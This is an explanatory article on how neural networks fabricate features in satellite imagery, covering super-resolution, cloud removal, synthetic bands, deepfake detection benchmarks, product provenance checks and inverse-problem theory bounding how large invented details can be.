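# Telling AI-fabricated features from real ones in satellite images, and how much can be checked in time

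## What counts as a fabricated feature, and where it comes from

Governments, companies and aid agencies use satellite images to map crops, monitor forests, find ships and assess disaster damage. For many users, neural networks now sharpen these images, fill in areas hidden by cloud, search for objects and write descriptions. The networks rely on patterns learned from their training images, and where the satellite data provide little information, those patterns determine what appears. The output can then include a building, road or field boundary that does not exist. Researchers usually call this a hallucination, though "fabricated feature" is more literal. Such features are hard to catch because they look plausible.

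### From light and echoes to pixels

An optical sensor records the sunlight that the ground reflects, in several separate wavelength bands. The blue, green and red bands make an ordinary colour picture. Near infrared, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, distinguishes vegetation from green paint, and short-wave infrared helps to map burned land. Optical sensors need daylight and a clear sky. A thermal sensor records the infrared radiation that the ground emits, so it works at night and its pixels track temperature. Thermal images usually have larger pixels than optical ones, and cloud blocks them too.

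Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses sideways towards the ground and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The resulting image looks like a photograph but has to be read differently. Calm water is dark because it reflects the pulse away from the sensor, while metal and wall corners are bright. A grainy noise called speckle covers the whole image. Hilltops and towers lean towards the sensor because their echoes return early. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a guide to making maps from Earth observation (EO) data, point out that the geometric distortions depend on terrain and viewing angle, so anyone with an elevation model can predict them.

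The satellite's instrument records the energy arriving from each small patch of ground as a number, and the grid of these numbers is the image. Customers usually download data that has been processed further. In Sialelli and colleagues' scheme, Level 0 is the raw signal, Level 1 adds calibration and position, Level 2 holds physical quantities such as surface reflectance, and Level 3 puts them on a regular grid, often by merging several dates. A Level 3 pixel may therefore mix light from different days, even though none of these steps needs a neural network.

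Ground sampling distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. It is 10 m at best for the European Sentinel-2 satellites and about 0.5 m for the commercial SkySat satellites. The pixels in a delivered file can be smaller than the ones the sensor sampled. Planet, which runs SkySat and the larger PlanetScope fleet, gives PlanetScope's sampling distance as 3.7 to 4.2 m but delivers the images at 3 m. This resampling adds pixels but no information. A car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 m covers roughly half of one PlanetScope sample and about thirty pixels in a SkySat image.

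### Where a network can add something

Cars are a standard example for super-resolution, which means producing an image with finer pixels than the sensor recorded. In *Planet SuperRes*, Davis, Perin and colleagues describe Planet's own product, which turns 3 m pixels into 2 m ones. Given an image of a dense car park, the network produced a convincing car park, but individual cars may have the wrong shape or orientation. Davis and colleagues checked the result against a 0.5 m SkySat image. The image pairs in Planet's dataset can be up to 12 hours apart, long enough for a car park to empty, so one missing car would be weak evidence of an error. The network also made blurred lettering on the roof of a San Francisco arena legible, but the paper shows that result beside only the 3 m input. The same process sharpens both letters and cars, and a viewer cannot tell from the output alone which details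 are real.

Cloud removal gives a network more room to fabricate, because an optical sensor records nothing of the ground under thick cloud. The network fills the gap using the surrounding area, images from other dates, radar, or patterns learned in training. In *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a cloud remover on a large pretrained image generator and compared the edges in its output with those in a clear image of the same place, over 111 test scenes. On average, 32.3% of the edges in the output had no match in the clear image, and 35.2% of the edges in the clear image were missing from the output. For an older, more specialised model, the figures were 21.0% and 46.5%, so the stronger generator missed fewer edges but added more that had no match. Lu and colleagues warn that the two models differ in design and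 training as well as in strength. A clear image from another date will also differ from the cloudy scene wherever the ground has changed. Even so, their examples include plausible boundaries that are absent from the clear image.

A model that translates radar images into optical ones starts from a complete measurement, but many different colour scenes fit the same pattern of radar echoes. *SAR-TopoGuard* (Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists field patterns, road-like strokes and water texture as features that such models make up. For one standard model, tested on 500 image patches at 10 m, about 27% of the edge pixels in the output matched an edge in the real optical image, and the output recovered about 30% of the real edges. Pixel-by-pixel matching is a strict test, and the models tested were weak by the usual measures of fidelity. The figures are a good reason for caution when identifying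 roads in a translated image, but they are less useful for estimating how the best current systems perform.

Synthetic bands are less conspicuous, because few people look directly at the layer that contains the invented data. Many cameras lack an infrared band, but a network can predict one from the visible colours. *Generation of the NIR Spectral Band for Satellite Images with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Illarionova, Shadrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that does this. A green roof and a green tree can have identical red, green and blue values but very different near-infrared ones, so the network uses shape and texture to tell them apart, which mostly works. Forest maps made with the generated band scored 0.947 on a 0-to-1 accuracy measure, against 0.953 with the real band and 0.914 with colour alone. However, the network also made an error in which a green lake might be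 treated as a lawn, so that the infrared layer shows vegetation on open water.

A model can have a low average error and still fail at the spot someone cares about. *SWIR-cGAN* (de Oliveira, Marujo and Körting, 2026) predicted two bands of short-wave infrared for Brazilian satellites that lack them. For the longer band, the mean error in cross-validation was about 0.015 in reflectance, but in one of the example images the errors in that band rose over a small area where a fire was burning. A fire gives off its own short-wave infrared, which the visible colours of the surrounding land do little to predict. An earlier study, *Spectral Synthesis for Satellite-to-Satellite Translation* (2020), had the same problem at 3.9 µm, a band widely used to detect fires, and concluded that this band carries information the other bands cannot supply.

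Object detection adds claims to an image, in the form of labeled boxes, without changing its pixels. If a ship detector puts a box around a few bright grains of speckle on open water, it has fabricated a vessel even though the image is unchanged. Written descriptions add claims more freely. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that, when asked about an aerial image, described a swing-like structure with a triangular roof and a hanging seat where nothing of the kind is visible.

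These steps can also follow one another in a single system. *GeoNLI* (2026) describes a system that converts radar images into optical-looking ones before a language model interprets them. The system labels an image "radar" if the image meets any one of several threshold tests. One test is μ²/σ² < 8, where μ is the mean brightness and σ its standard deviation. This means a standard deviation above about 35% of the mean, which an ordinary optical scene with bright roofs and dark shadows can easily have. Because meeting any one test is enough, adding tests can only make it more likely that an optical image is labelled radar, although *GeoNLI* argues that having several makes this very unlikely. A mislabelled optical image would go through the radar translator and come out partly invented before the language model produced any text.

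### The definition and its edges

A fabricated feature is a plausible feature that an AI model added to its output and that does not exist on the ground. The word "plausible" excludes smears and warped shapes that a viewer spots at once. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, which deals with faces and everyday photographs, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) call those Type I and use Type II for details that look reasonable but disagree with the true scene. They also exclude blur and missing texture, which make an image worse without adding anything false.

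The condition "absent from the ground" excludes guesses that turn out to be right. Planet describes a hallucination to its customers as the model's best-educated guess where the image lacks information, such as a truck in a distant car park. If a truck really stood there, the guess was right even though the data didn't support it. This matters because most checks on an image measure support, meaning whether the data required the feature. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) develops the theory of how far reconstructions can be trusted on such grounds. Finding out whether the feature exists usually requires a second look at the place.

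Several other errors resemble fabrication but need different remedies. One is omission, where the output leaves out a real feature. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model failed to mention vehicles entering a car park. The same error can be both a fabrication and an omission, as when a network replaces a road hidden by cloud with unbroken field.

A wrong label is attached to an object that does exist. *Beyond Binary Rooftop Mapping* (2026) sorted Swiss roofs into four classes by their suitability for planting, and accuracy was about the same with each of three image sources. The paper's explanation is that the difference between "potential green" and "not suitable" depends on the roof's structure, which no optical image shows. A wrong shape also belongs to a real object. The Satlas map from the Allen Institute, an AI research organisation, drew some rectangular buildings as trapezoids,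 according to ZME Science's *New AI can make zoom and enhance satellite imagery making it sharper*.

Sensor artefacts come from the instrument rather than from a network. Since 2003, for example, a broken mirror mechanism has left wedge-shaped gaps over roughly 22% of every Landsat 7 scene. The distinction is less clear when a network enhances an artefact. *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024) reports that a restoration network for astronomical images produced small point-like sources that were missing from much deeper exposures of the same sky. The underlying pixels were already slightly raised in the input, perhaps because of noise, bad pixels or cosmic rays, and the paper concludes that the network did not hallucinate the sources. Jin and colleagues would probably disagree, since their definition covers content that a procedure "substantially amplified" as well as content it introduced. Their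 definition seems safer for satellite work. If a network turns a raised pixel into a crisp vehicle, the pixel is an artefact but the vehicle is the network's contribution, and an analyst who saw only the finished image would take it for a real vehicle whether the network had amplified something or invented it.

An out-of-date image was accurate when it was recorded, so the remedy is to state its date. A deliberate forgery differs from a legitimate product more in intent than in technique. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) covers the same band-generating networks that legitimate products use.

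Two cases are hard to fit to the definition. In the first, a network sharpens a 10 m image of a real forest and covers it with individual tree crowns, none of which matches an actual tree. *Hallucination Score* (2025), which rates sharpened everyday photographs, would accept most of these crowns because it penalizes changes to a scene's content but not new texture that looks in place to a human observer. That leniency has some merit. *InfScene-SR* (2026), on sharpening large satellite scenes, describes misplaced texture as a faint, even grain in an error map, where an inserted object would appear as a compact bright blob. A program that mapped land from its sharpened images did almost as well as on real high-resolution ones (an overlap score of 0.755 against 0.758). The invented crowns are therefore harmless when the question is whether the land is forested, but they mislead anyone counting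 trees or looking for the gap left by a few felled ones, because each crown would be taken for a real tree in that spot.

In the second case the output draws a real road 5 m from its true position. Sarkar and colleagues would count this as hallucination, because they use the term for displaced structure as well as invented and removed structure. The edge test of Lu and colleagues allows one pixel of slack, so its result would depend on the pixel size. With 10 m pixels the shift is half a pixel and passes. With 2 m pixels it is two and a half pixels, and the test counts the road twice, as an invented edge and as a missing one. The network doesn't always cause the shift. Standard Sentinel-1 radar products ignore local relief until someone corrects them against an elevation model, so a road on a hillside can be out of place before any network processes the image. It makes more sense to call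 this a position error on a real road. The error doesn't matter to someone asking whether a village has road access. But it may change the answer for someone asking whether the road crosses a property line, and then "a road on this parcel" is a fabricated feature.

In both cases, whether something is fabricated depends on the claim someone intends to draw from the image, so that claim has to be stated in words first, including the place and the tolerance for error.

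### Counting the errors

Five terms from the study of detectors recur in measurements of fabricated features. The table shows hypothetical counts for a detector that searches 10,000 image tiles for new roads.

| | New road on the ground | No new road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a road | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Detector reports nothing | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

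The base rate is how often the feature occurs in the data, here in 100 of 10,000 tiles, or 1%. Recall is the share of real features that the detector finds, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that it flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of its reports that are true, 90 of 585, or about 15%. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. If the detector is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 reports made with 80% confidence should be real.

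A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate is wrong in more than five in six of its reports, because new roads are rare. Some authors instead use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, so it helps to ask for the counts. Even so, the counts in the table don't separate the different kinds of error. Some of the 495 false alarms will be dry riverbeds mislabeled as roads, and some will be nothing at all.

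An analyst with a doubtful feature and a written claim starts by tracing the product back to its sensor to learn which of these networks processed it. The analyst then considers what that sensor's data could settle and compares the output with the original measurement. At that point the analyst can also look at the model's own uncertainty, and checks the sentences of any written description separately. If doubt remains, the analyst can look at the same place with a different sensor. The analyst then weighs the results together, allowing for the base rate and for causes that could have misled several checks at once. If the deadline arrives before the checks are complete, the analyst sends a provisional alert marked as unconfirmed.

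## Tracing a product back to its sensor

Tracing a product means finding out which instrument took the image, when, and what anyone did to the data afterwards. The European Space Agency's *EO data provenance with KSI blockchain* (2020) defines traceability as "the record of processing steps". If one of those steps used a neural network, the analyst also needs the data from before that step.

### What the record should hold

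datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, recommends recording the sensor, the exact time, the location and the processing, such as atmospheric correction and reprojection. That would do for an ordinary product. For an AI product the analyst also needs to know which model ran and which pixels it generated. The table shows a fuller record for a hypothetical product in which a network has replaced the cloudy parts of a Sentinel-2 scene.

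| Item | Example | What the analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene identifier | The product name in the archive | Find the original |
| Acquisition time | 20 April 2023, 10:00 UTC | Rule out an image older than the event |
| Processing level | Level 1, then cloud removal | Separate calibration from steps that can invent content |
| Model version | Cloud remover 2.1 | Look up the model's known errors, or run it again |
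| Mask of generated pixels | 14% of the scene | See whether the doubtful feature lies in a filled area |
| Link to the original data | Archive address and checksum | Compare the output with the measurement |

The mask only helps if the network left some pixels unchanged. A super-resolution network computes every pixel of its output, so the mask would cover the whole image, and the link to the original matters more. If a producer supplies neither, the analyst has to treat every pixel as possibly generated.

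### Looking up the scene

A Sentinel-2 product's name contains much of the record of its origin, as in `S2A_MSIL1C_20230420T100021_N0509_R122_T33UVP_20230420T120027`. S2A is the satellite, MSI is the instrument and L1C is the processing level. The observation began at 10:00:21 UTC on 20 April 2023. N0509 is the version of the processing software, R122 is the orbit track and T33UVP is the map tile. The last time stamp distinguishes products made from the same pass.

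The official archive for these images is the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, run for the European Union's Earth observation programme. Sentinel Hub says the archive holds all Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images, and CloudFerro's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem* explains that general users can search it for free through several catalogues. For a commercial image, the analyst needs the company's own catalogue.

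The archive also runs a Traceability Service, which keeps signed notes, or traces, on the history of each product. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem specification for the service allows a check along these lines:

1. Search the archive for the product name or, if the file has lost its name, for the place and date.
2. Compute the file's checksum, a short code derived from its contents, and query the service to see whether it belongs to that product. This needs no account.
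3. Read the traces, which cover creation, copying, deletion and obsolescence. An operator might mark a product obsolete because of faulty calibration, for example.
4. Follow any listed inputs back from Level 2 to Level 1 and Level 0.
5. Download the original and look at the place in question.

Changing a single pixel changes the checksum, but so does cropping the image or saving it in another format. A mismatch is therefore a reason to fetch the original rather than evidence of forgery. The traces can include separate checksums for individual bands, so someone who has only the near-infrared file can still check it.

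The last step is the most useful one. If the feature is clearly visible in the original, no later network put it there.

### What a signature proves

A producer signs a file by combining its checksum with a private key, which is a secret number, to make a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

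The instructions for *trace cli*, the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem's command-line tool for checking products, take the public key from the trace itself, and a successful check prints "Verified OK". A forger could create a new pair of keys, sign a false trace and get the same message. The analyst should fetch the trace from the service rather than from whoever sent the image, because the service accepts new traces only from authorised users and derives the stated origin from the submitter's identity.

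Content credentials apply the same idea to pictures in general. They are signed records, attached to a file, that show who made it and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops the open standard for them. According to datos.gob.es, the model is directly applicable to satellite images. But a screenshot doesn't keep the credentials, so their absence is only weak evidence that an image is fabricated.

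Neither method tests whether the features in an image are real. Suppose a company downloads a genuine Sentinel-2 scene, sharpens it with a network that adds a track across a field, and signs the output. Although the track is fabricated, the scene identifier is real, the link leads to the right original, the signature is valid and the company has declared the sharpening. The Traceability Service has the same limit, because it compares checksums and does not examine what an image shows.

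### The Google Earth case

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see there. Google suggested uses such as property plans and a view of Pompeii before the eruption, according to Matt Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Korda used the tool to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. NPR reporters generated images of a fire on Iran's Kharg Island and a flood at the US Capitol (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, told NPR that the tool refused none of his requests, which included a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza.

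Google withdrew the feature the next day. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) quotes Google's statement, which acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth". Google said it had seen professionals put the feature to good use, but had also seen people share screenshots that appeared to break its policies. It said it would work on stronger guardrails.

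Before the withdrawal, Google had defended the feature by pointing to SynthID, an invisible watermark in every generated image that its Gemini app and Lens search tool could detect. Korda replied that researchers had quickly disproved this claim, and that a casual viewer wouldn't bother to check anyway. The second objection seems stronger, since it would hold even if the watermark were perfect. Finding a watermark also shows only that a Google tool made or altered the picture, and a missing one doesn't show that the picture is real, because another generator could have made it.

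Critics also worried about trust in the platform itself. In *Adding an AI tool to Google Earth shook our trust in maps*, Cheshire (2026) took the backlash as a sign of how heavily users rely on satellite maps as evidence. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake. Signed originals would be most useful against that tactic, because an investigator could produce the archived scene and show that nobody had changed it.

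Finding that an image is fake reveals little about conditions on the ground. In an earlier case, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian media carried pictures of a damaged US base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth images and Google's AI. Real satellite images later showed that the base had been damaged, but the damage differed from that in the pictures. An analyst who found no satellite scene behind the pictures would have been wrong to conclude that the base was intact.

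### Detecting synthetic images from their pixels

A screenshot on social media usually has no record, so only the pixels can be examined. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues introduced the term "deep fake geography" for false but realistic satellite scenes. They made theirs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. *RSFAKE-1M* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhao's group detected the fakes with hand-designed measures of spatial pattern, texture and frequency.

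Those fakes are now easy to spot. In *SFNet*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2021 detector called Geo-DefakeHop on Zhao's fakes of Beijing, and it classified every image in the Seattle set correctly. They then tested it on a harder collection of 4,742 images, which included hand-edited pictures and the output of diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Its accuracy there was 66.64%, even after training on half of the collection. Qi and colleagues' own detector, which combines visible patterns with frequency patterns, reached 81.82%.

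High detection scores often depend on testing with fakes similar to those used in training. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) reported a score of 95.11% for a vision transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image, and 87.02% for an older design. But the test images came from the same two GAN datasets as the training images, so the result is weak evidence of performance on fakes from other generators.

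Tan and colleagues tested that with 500,000 real images and 500,000 fakes from ten diffusion models. A standard image classifier trained on all ten scored 99.88%. When they trained it on only one generator, GeoSynth with text prompts, it scored 50.01% on images from another, DiffusionSat, which is about the same as random guessing.

The most recent and most demanding test was reported in *GDD* by Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They assembled 18,410 images: 8,500 real ones from six collections, 7,500 wholly synthetic ones from eight generators and 2,410 altered ones. They trained five detectors on part of the set and held back three generators and three of the real collections. The table gives the share of images that each detector classified correctly.

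| Detector | Familiar generators and real sources | New generators | New generators and new real sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

One problem was false alarms on real images from unfamiliar collections. Co-Spy labelled 272 of 333 real images from one such collection as fake. The detectors had the most trouble with cloud, low contrast and bare land without buildings or trees, all of which are common in satellite archives. Raising the contrast reduced AIDE's false alarms on that collection from 100 to 81 but increased DINOv3-sup's from 40 to 44.

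The detectors also missed many images from RSPaint, a model that paints new content into existing scenes. DINOv3-sup classified 232 of 333 as real. *SimLBR* (2026) claims that the detector it introduces, also called SimLBR, generalizes to any generator, but the detector missed 164 of the 333. This weakness is worrying because a mostly real scene with one invented object is what an analyst is most likely to face.

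As with the detector of new roads, a low base rate makes a positive result even weaker evidence. On new generators and sources, DINOv3-sup caught 72% of the fakes and flagged 7% of the real images. If one image in a hundred were fake, about nine in ten of the images it flagged would be real.

Files also change as people share them. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which is where many detectors look for traces of a generator. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed above 99% after compression at quality 65 but fell to roughly 50 to 70% when the images were shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. Compression did more harm in tests on everyday pictures. In *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), one detector fell from 91.3% to 74.7% as JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 30, although the paper's own method lost only about two points and also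 held up under resizing. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) found that even slight compression led many detectors to accept fakes as real. *DailyBench* (2026) reports a similar decline on current generators, including the model that Google put into Google Earth.

The results may disagree because all of Tan's real images came from a single collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection by features that survive compression. Arndt and colleagues did not test compression or resizing. Until someone tests both on varied satellite images, a "real" verdict on a small, compressed screenshot deserves little weight.

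### Locating the altered pixels

For a doubtful feature, a map of altered pixels is more useful than a verdict on the whole image. The Oak Ridge group began with a small dataset for this purpose, described in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026). It contains 30 altered and 30 authentic images, with exact masks of the changes and details of how the satellite took each picture. The group placed objects by hand and matched their size in metres, because an object at the wrong scale would give the fake away.

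GDD extends this to 2,410 altered images. Arndt and colleagues scored the program TruFor by F1, which is 1 when the predicted and true masks coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. TruFor scored 0.620 as supplied. After training on GDD it scored 0.795 overall, with 0.890 on images where only the altered patch came from a generator and 0.747 on images the generator had entirely redrawn. All the generated alterations came from one model, and the test contained no unfamiliar type of alteration, so performance on new tools could be much worse.

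TruFor scored 0.951 on an older dataset, FLDCF, after training on its images, but that same version scored only 0.266 on GDD. Arndt and colleagues criticise FLDCF because its networks were used to restore randomly masked areas instead of inserting particular objects. This is a poor imitation of forgery, but it resembles cloud removal fairly well. The 0.951 score therefore suggests that an analyst who knew which network had filled the gaps, and could train on its output, might recover a missing mask of generated pixels. Nobody in these studies tried this on a real cloud-removal product.

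### What tracing cannot catch

Even a perfect detector would only establish that the company's sharpened scene was AI-generated, which the company had already said. It would not help the analyst determine which features were real, because the network produced the correct roads and barns by the same process as the false track.

Tracing also misses omissions. If a cloud-removal tool paints over a road, the file still has a valid signature and a complete record, and nothing in that record would prompt anyone to look for a road. Wrong labels on real objects go undetected for the same reason. If a neural network altered the image and its use was not declared, the analyst would see only a changed checksum, which harmless cropping would also produce.

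Opening the original image can expose some of these errors, but only if the sensor could have recorded the feature. The false track might be only 3 m wide, and Sentinel-2 pixels are 10 m across, so the original may not show whether the track exists.

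## What a sensor's data can and cannot settle

A 3 m track crossing a 10 m pixel fills about 30% of it. If a field with a track and a slightly paler field without one produce the same pixel values, no software can tell from those values which field is there. So before checking anyone's answer, an analyst needs to know whether the data can settle the question. Mathematicians call the task of working back from a measurement to the scene behind it an inverse problem. Much of the theory comes from medical scanning, where faster scans record less data.

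### One pixel and a shed

The problem is usually written as y = f(x) + e, where y is the measurement the analyst has and e is noise. The scene x is a list of reflectances for small cells of ground, and the forward model f predicts what the sensor would record from that scene.

The null space contains every change to a scene that leaves the predicted measurement unchanged. For example, if a sensor records only the average of two cells, brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount doesn't change the measurement. The feasible set contains all the realistic scenes that could have produced the measurement, given the noise. The null space depends only on the sensor, but the feasible set also depends on the noise and on which scenes count as realistic.

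Suppose one 10 m pixel covers sixteen cells, each 2.5 m wide, and a 5 by 2.5 m shed fills two of them. The roof has a reflectance of 0.40 and the ground around it 0.16, so the pixel's value is (2 × 0.40 + 14 × 0.16) / 16 = 0.19. Several other scenes give the same value.

| Scene | Reflectance of the sixteen cells | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Bare soil | 16 cells at 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Shed on darker ground | 2 at 0.40, 14 at 0.16 | 0.19 |
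| Larger shed on still darker ground | 4 at 0.40, 12 at 0.12 | 0.19 |
| One small, very bright object | 1 at 0.64, 15 at 0.16 | 0.19 |

Turning the bare soil into the small shed adds 0.21 to two cells and subtracts 0.03 from each of the other fourteen. These changes add up to zero, so the difference between the two scenes lies in the null space. The shed fits into the pixel in 24 ways, all with the same average. The pixel alone therefore can't show whether a shed exists or where it stands.

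A real image offers more clues than a single pixel. The optics spread some light into neighbouring pixels, which gives a weak indication of position, and a roof that matches the soil in red light may differ from it in the near infrared. If every other pixel in a ploughed field reads 0.16, a brighter pixel probably contains something brighter than the soil, though it could be a patch of dry earth. A track leaves a row of slightly bright pixels, which is decent evidence of a line. But a 3 m track and a 1.5 m track with twice the contrast leave the same trace, so the data may show that a track exists but not how wide it is.

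A model that turns 10 m pixels into 2.5 m ones has to produce sixteen values for each one recorded, in every band. If each recorded value is a simple average of those sixteen, then fifteen of every sixteen dimensions of the output lie in the null space, meaning the output can change along them without changing the recorded data.

### Separating the measured part from the rest

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) shows how to split a reconstructed image into a measured part, which the data determine, and a null-space part, which they don't. For the pixel with the shed, the measured part is a uniform 0.19, and the null-space part is +0.21 in two cells and −0.03 in the rest. In practice, the paper also assigns to the null space any component that the instrument records so faintly that noise would swamp it.

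They then define a separate error map for each part. The map for the measured part compares the output with what the data support, so anyone with the measurement and the forward model can compute it. The null-space map compares the output with the true object, so researchers can compute it only in experiments where they already know the truth. An analyst who doubts that a shed is real has no such reference, and the shed's shape and position lie almost entirely in the null-space part.

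Setting the null-space part to zero would remove every fabricated detail of this kind. But Bhadra and colleagues point out that the resulting image still has artefacts, because it leaves out that part of the object. In the example, the image would show uniform soil in place of every real shed.

### Accuracy that the data do not support

Training usually rewards a network for reproducing its training images as closely as possible. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) proved that doing this too well causes a network to fabricate details. Suppose a detail changes the sensor's measurement by at most a small amount δ. Suppose also that a network reproduces a scene containing the detail to within δ, and that any change in its input changes its output by at most L times as much. If the network is then given a measurement of the same scene without the detail, with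 noise of up to δ, the two measurements differ by at most 2δ, so the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The network therefore adds the missing detail, producing an image within (1 + 2L)δ of the scene that contains it.

They demonstrated this using a brain scan with two artificial details added, a Mickey Mouse figure in the null space and a thumb that left a large trace in the data. The simulated scanner recorded a fifth of the full data. After training on the altered scan, the network reconstructed that scan accurately. When given data from the original scan, it added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

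That network can be stable, meaning that small changes in the data produce only small changes in its output. A network can avoid confusing two such scenes only by becoming unstable. Suppose the shed's roof were slightly brighter, giving its pixel a value of 0.191, while bare soil gave 0.190. A network could learn to draw a shed at 0.191 and soil at 0.190, and it would be right about both training images. Noise of 0.001 would then be enough to add or remove a shed. Gottschling and colleagues also trained three networks on the same images with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise. The more noise they used in training, the more stable and less accurate the network was.

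They also proved that, for any stable network that does well on a finite training set, there are infinitely many larger collections of scenes on which it fabricates details with high probability. The training set in the proof could include the test images as well, so this isn't ordinary overfitting. But they constructed those collections for the proof, so it gives no rate of fabrication for real farmland or towns. The same theorem shows that a method with the right information about the collection can avoid these errors.

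### How large a fabricated detail can be

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, David Iagaru and colleagues put limits on the size of fabricated details. They assume that the noise added to the measurement never exceeds ε and that the model's outputs look realistic. A model is consistent if applying the forward model to its output reproduces the measurement to within ε.

A consistent model can fabricate only details that change the predicted measurement by at most 2ε, because the true scene and the model's output each match the actual measurement to within ε. If ε is 0.005 in the shed example, the limit is 0.01. Adding the roof to ground with a value of 0.16 and changing nothing else would raise the pixel by 0.03, so a consistent model cannot do it. It can still turn uniform soil with a value of 0.19 into a shed on darker ground, because the darker ground offsets the brightness the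 roof adds.

Their other main result uses the diameter of the feasible set, which is the largest distance between any two scenes in it. Suppose we consider only the bare soil and the 24 positions of the small shed, and measure distance by adding up the differences over all sixteen cells. Two sheds with no cell in common differ by 0.24 in four cells, so the diameter is 0.96. Any single image must be at least 0.48 away from one of those two scenes, because if it were closer to both, they would be less than 0.96 apart.

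From this Iagaru and colleagues prove that a model will fabricate details of any given size below half the diameter if it meets either of these conditions:

- It is consistent, and its outputs for the same measurement differ from one another by no more than that size.
- It is too stable, so its output moves by no more than that size whatever the noise.

Both conditions seem desirable, since a buyer comparing products would probably prefer one that matched the data, gave the same answer each time and ignored noise. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make a network more robust, doesn't protect against fabricated features because it makes the network more stable.

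The theorem guarantees an error for at least one scene in the feasible set, which may not be the scene on the ground. A model can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving widely varied outputs or a single unrealistic one. For example, an image halfway between the two sheds would have four cells at 0.28, a faint smear that no one would take for two roofs. That image would be less useful as a picture, but it would reflect more accurately what the data can settle.

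This result also concerns the worst case. For the average case, *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) shows that the smallest achievable error is between half the average kernel size and the full average kernel size. The average kernel size averages the distances between scenes that share a measurement, while the worst-case result uses the largest distance.

### Estimating the ambiguity from a library of scenes

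Nobody can list every realistic scene, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a library of examples:

1. Collect high-resolution scenes of the relevant kind.
2. Apply the forward model to each one to predict its measurement.
3. Keep the scenes whose predictions match the real measurement to within the noise bound.
4. Calculate the distance between every pair of the remaining scenes, and take the largest.

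The estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the library grows, provided that the sampling could eventually reach every kind of realistic scene. The worst error is therefore at least half the estimate, but it could exceed the estimate itself. If no scene survives step 3, the method gives no answer. If only one does, the estimated diameter is zero, but this may just be because the library is too small.

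They tested the method on sharpening Sentinel-2 images from 10 m to 2.5 m. The dataset contained 179 pairs, in which software had made each 10 m image by shrinking the 2.5 m one. Two whole landscapes almost never match, so they searched for matches among more than 160,000 patches cut from the images, each 40 m across. They then compared the estimated diameters with the errors of an existing diffusion model. The largest errors were often close to the theoretical minimum of half the diameter. They explain this by saying that the model's outputs were near the centre of the feasible set and therefore not sharp.

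Matching patches separately can exaggerate the ambiguity. In one case, the method offered farmland in the middle of a forest as an alternative, which fitted the data but was unlikely given the surroundings. The limited library makes the ambiguity look smaller, because it leaves out alternatives that exist in the world. The diameters are best read as a guide to where sharpening is risky.

Iagaru and colleagues propose a more direct test for a particular feature. The analyst chooses an alternative, such as the same place without the building, and computes how it differs from the model's output. Software removes the part of that difference that would change the measurement and adds the rest to the model's output. If the resulting image looks realistic, the analyst cannot rule out the alternative from the data. If not, the feature has left too large a trace in the measurement for a consistent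 model to have fabricated it.

In one Sentinel-2 example, Iagaru and colleagues replaced buildings in good condition with buildings in poor condition. The altered image still looked realistic, so no model could determine the buildings' condition from the 10 m data. In another example, they tried to remove a group of houses, but the houses only became blurred because they had left a substantial trace in the measurement. Any model consistent with the measurement would have to show a similar structure there, and the researchers conclude that the analyst can trust that structure.

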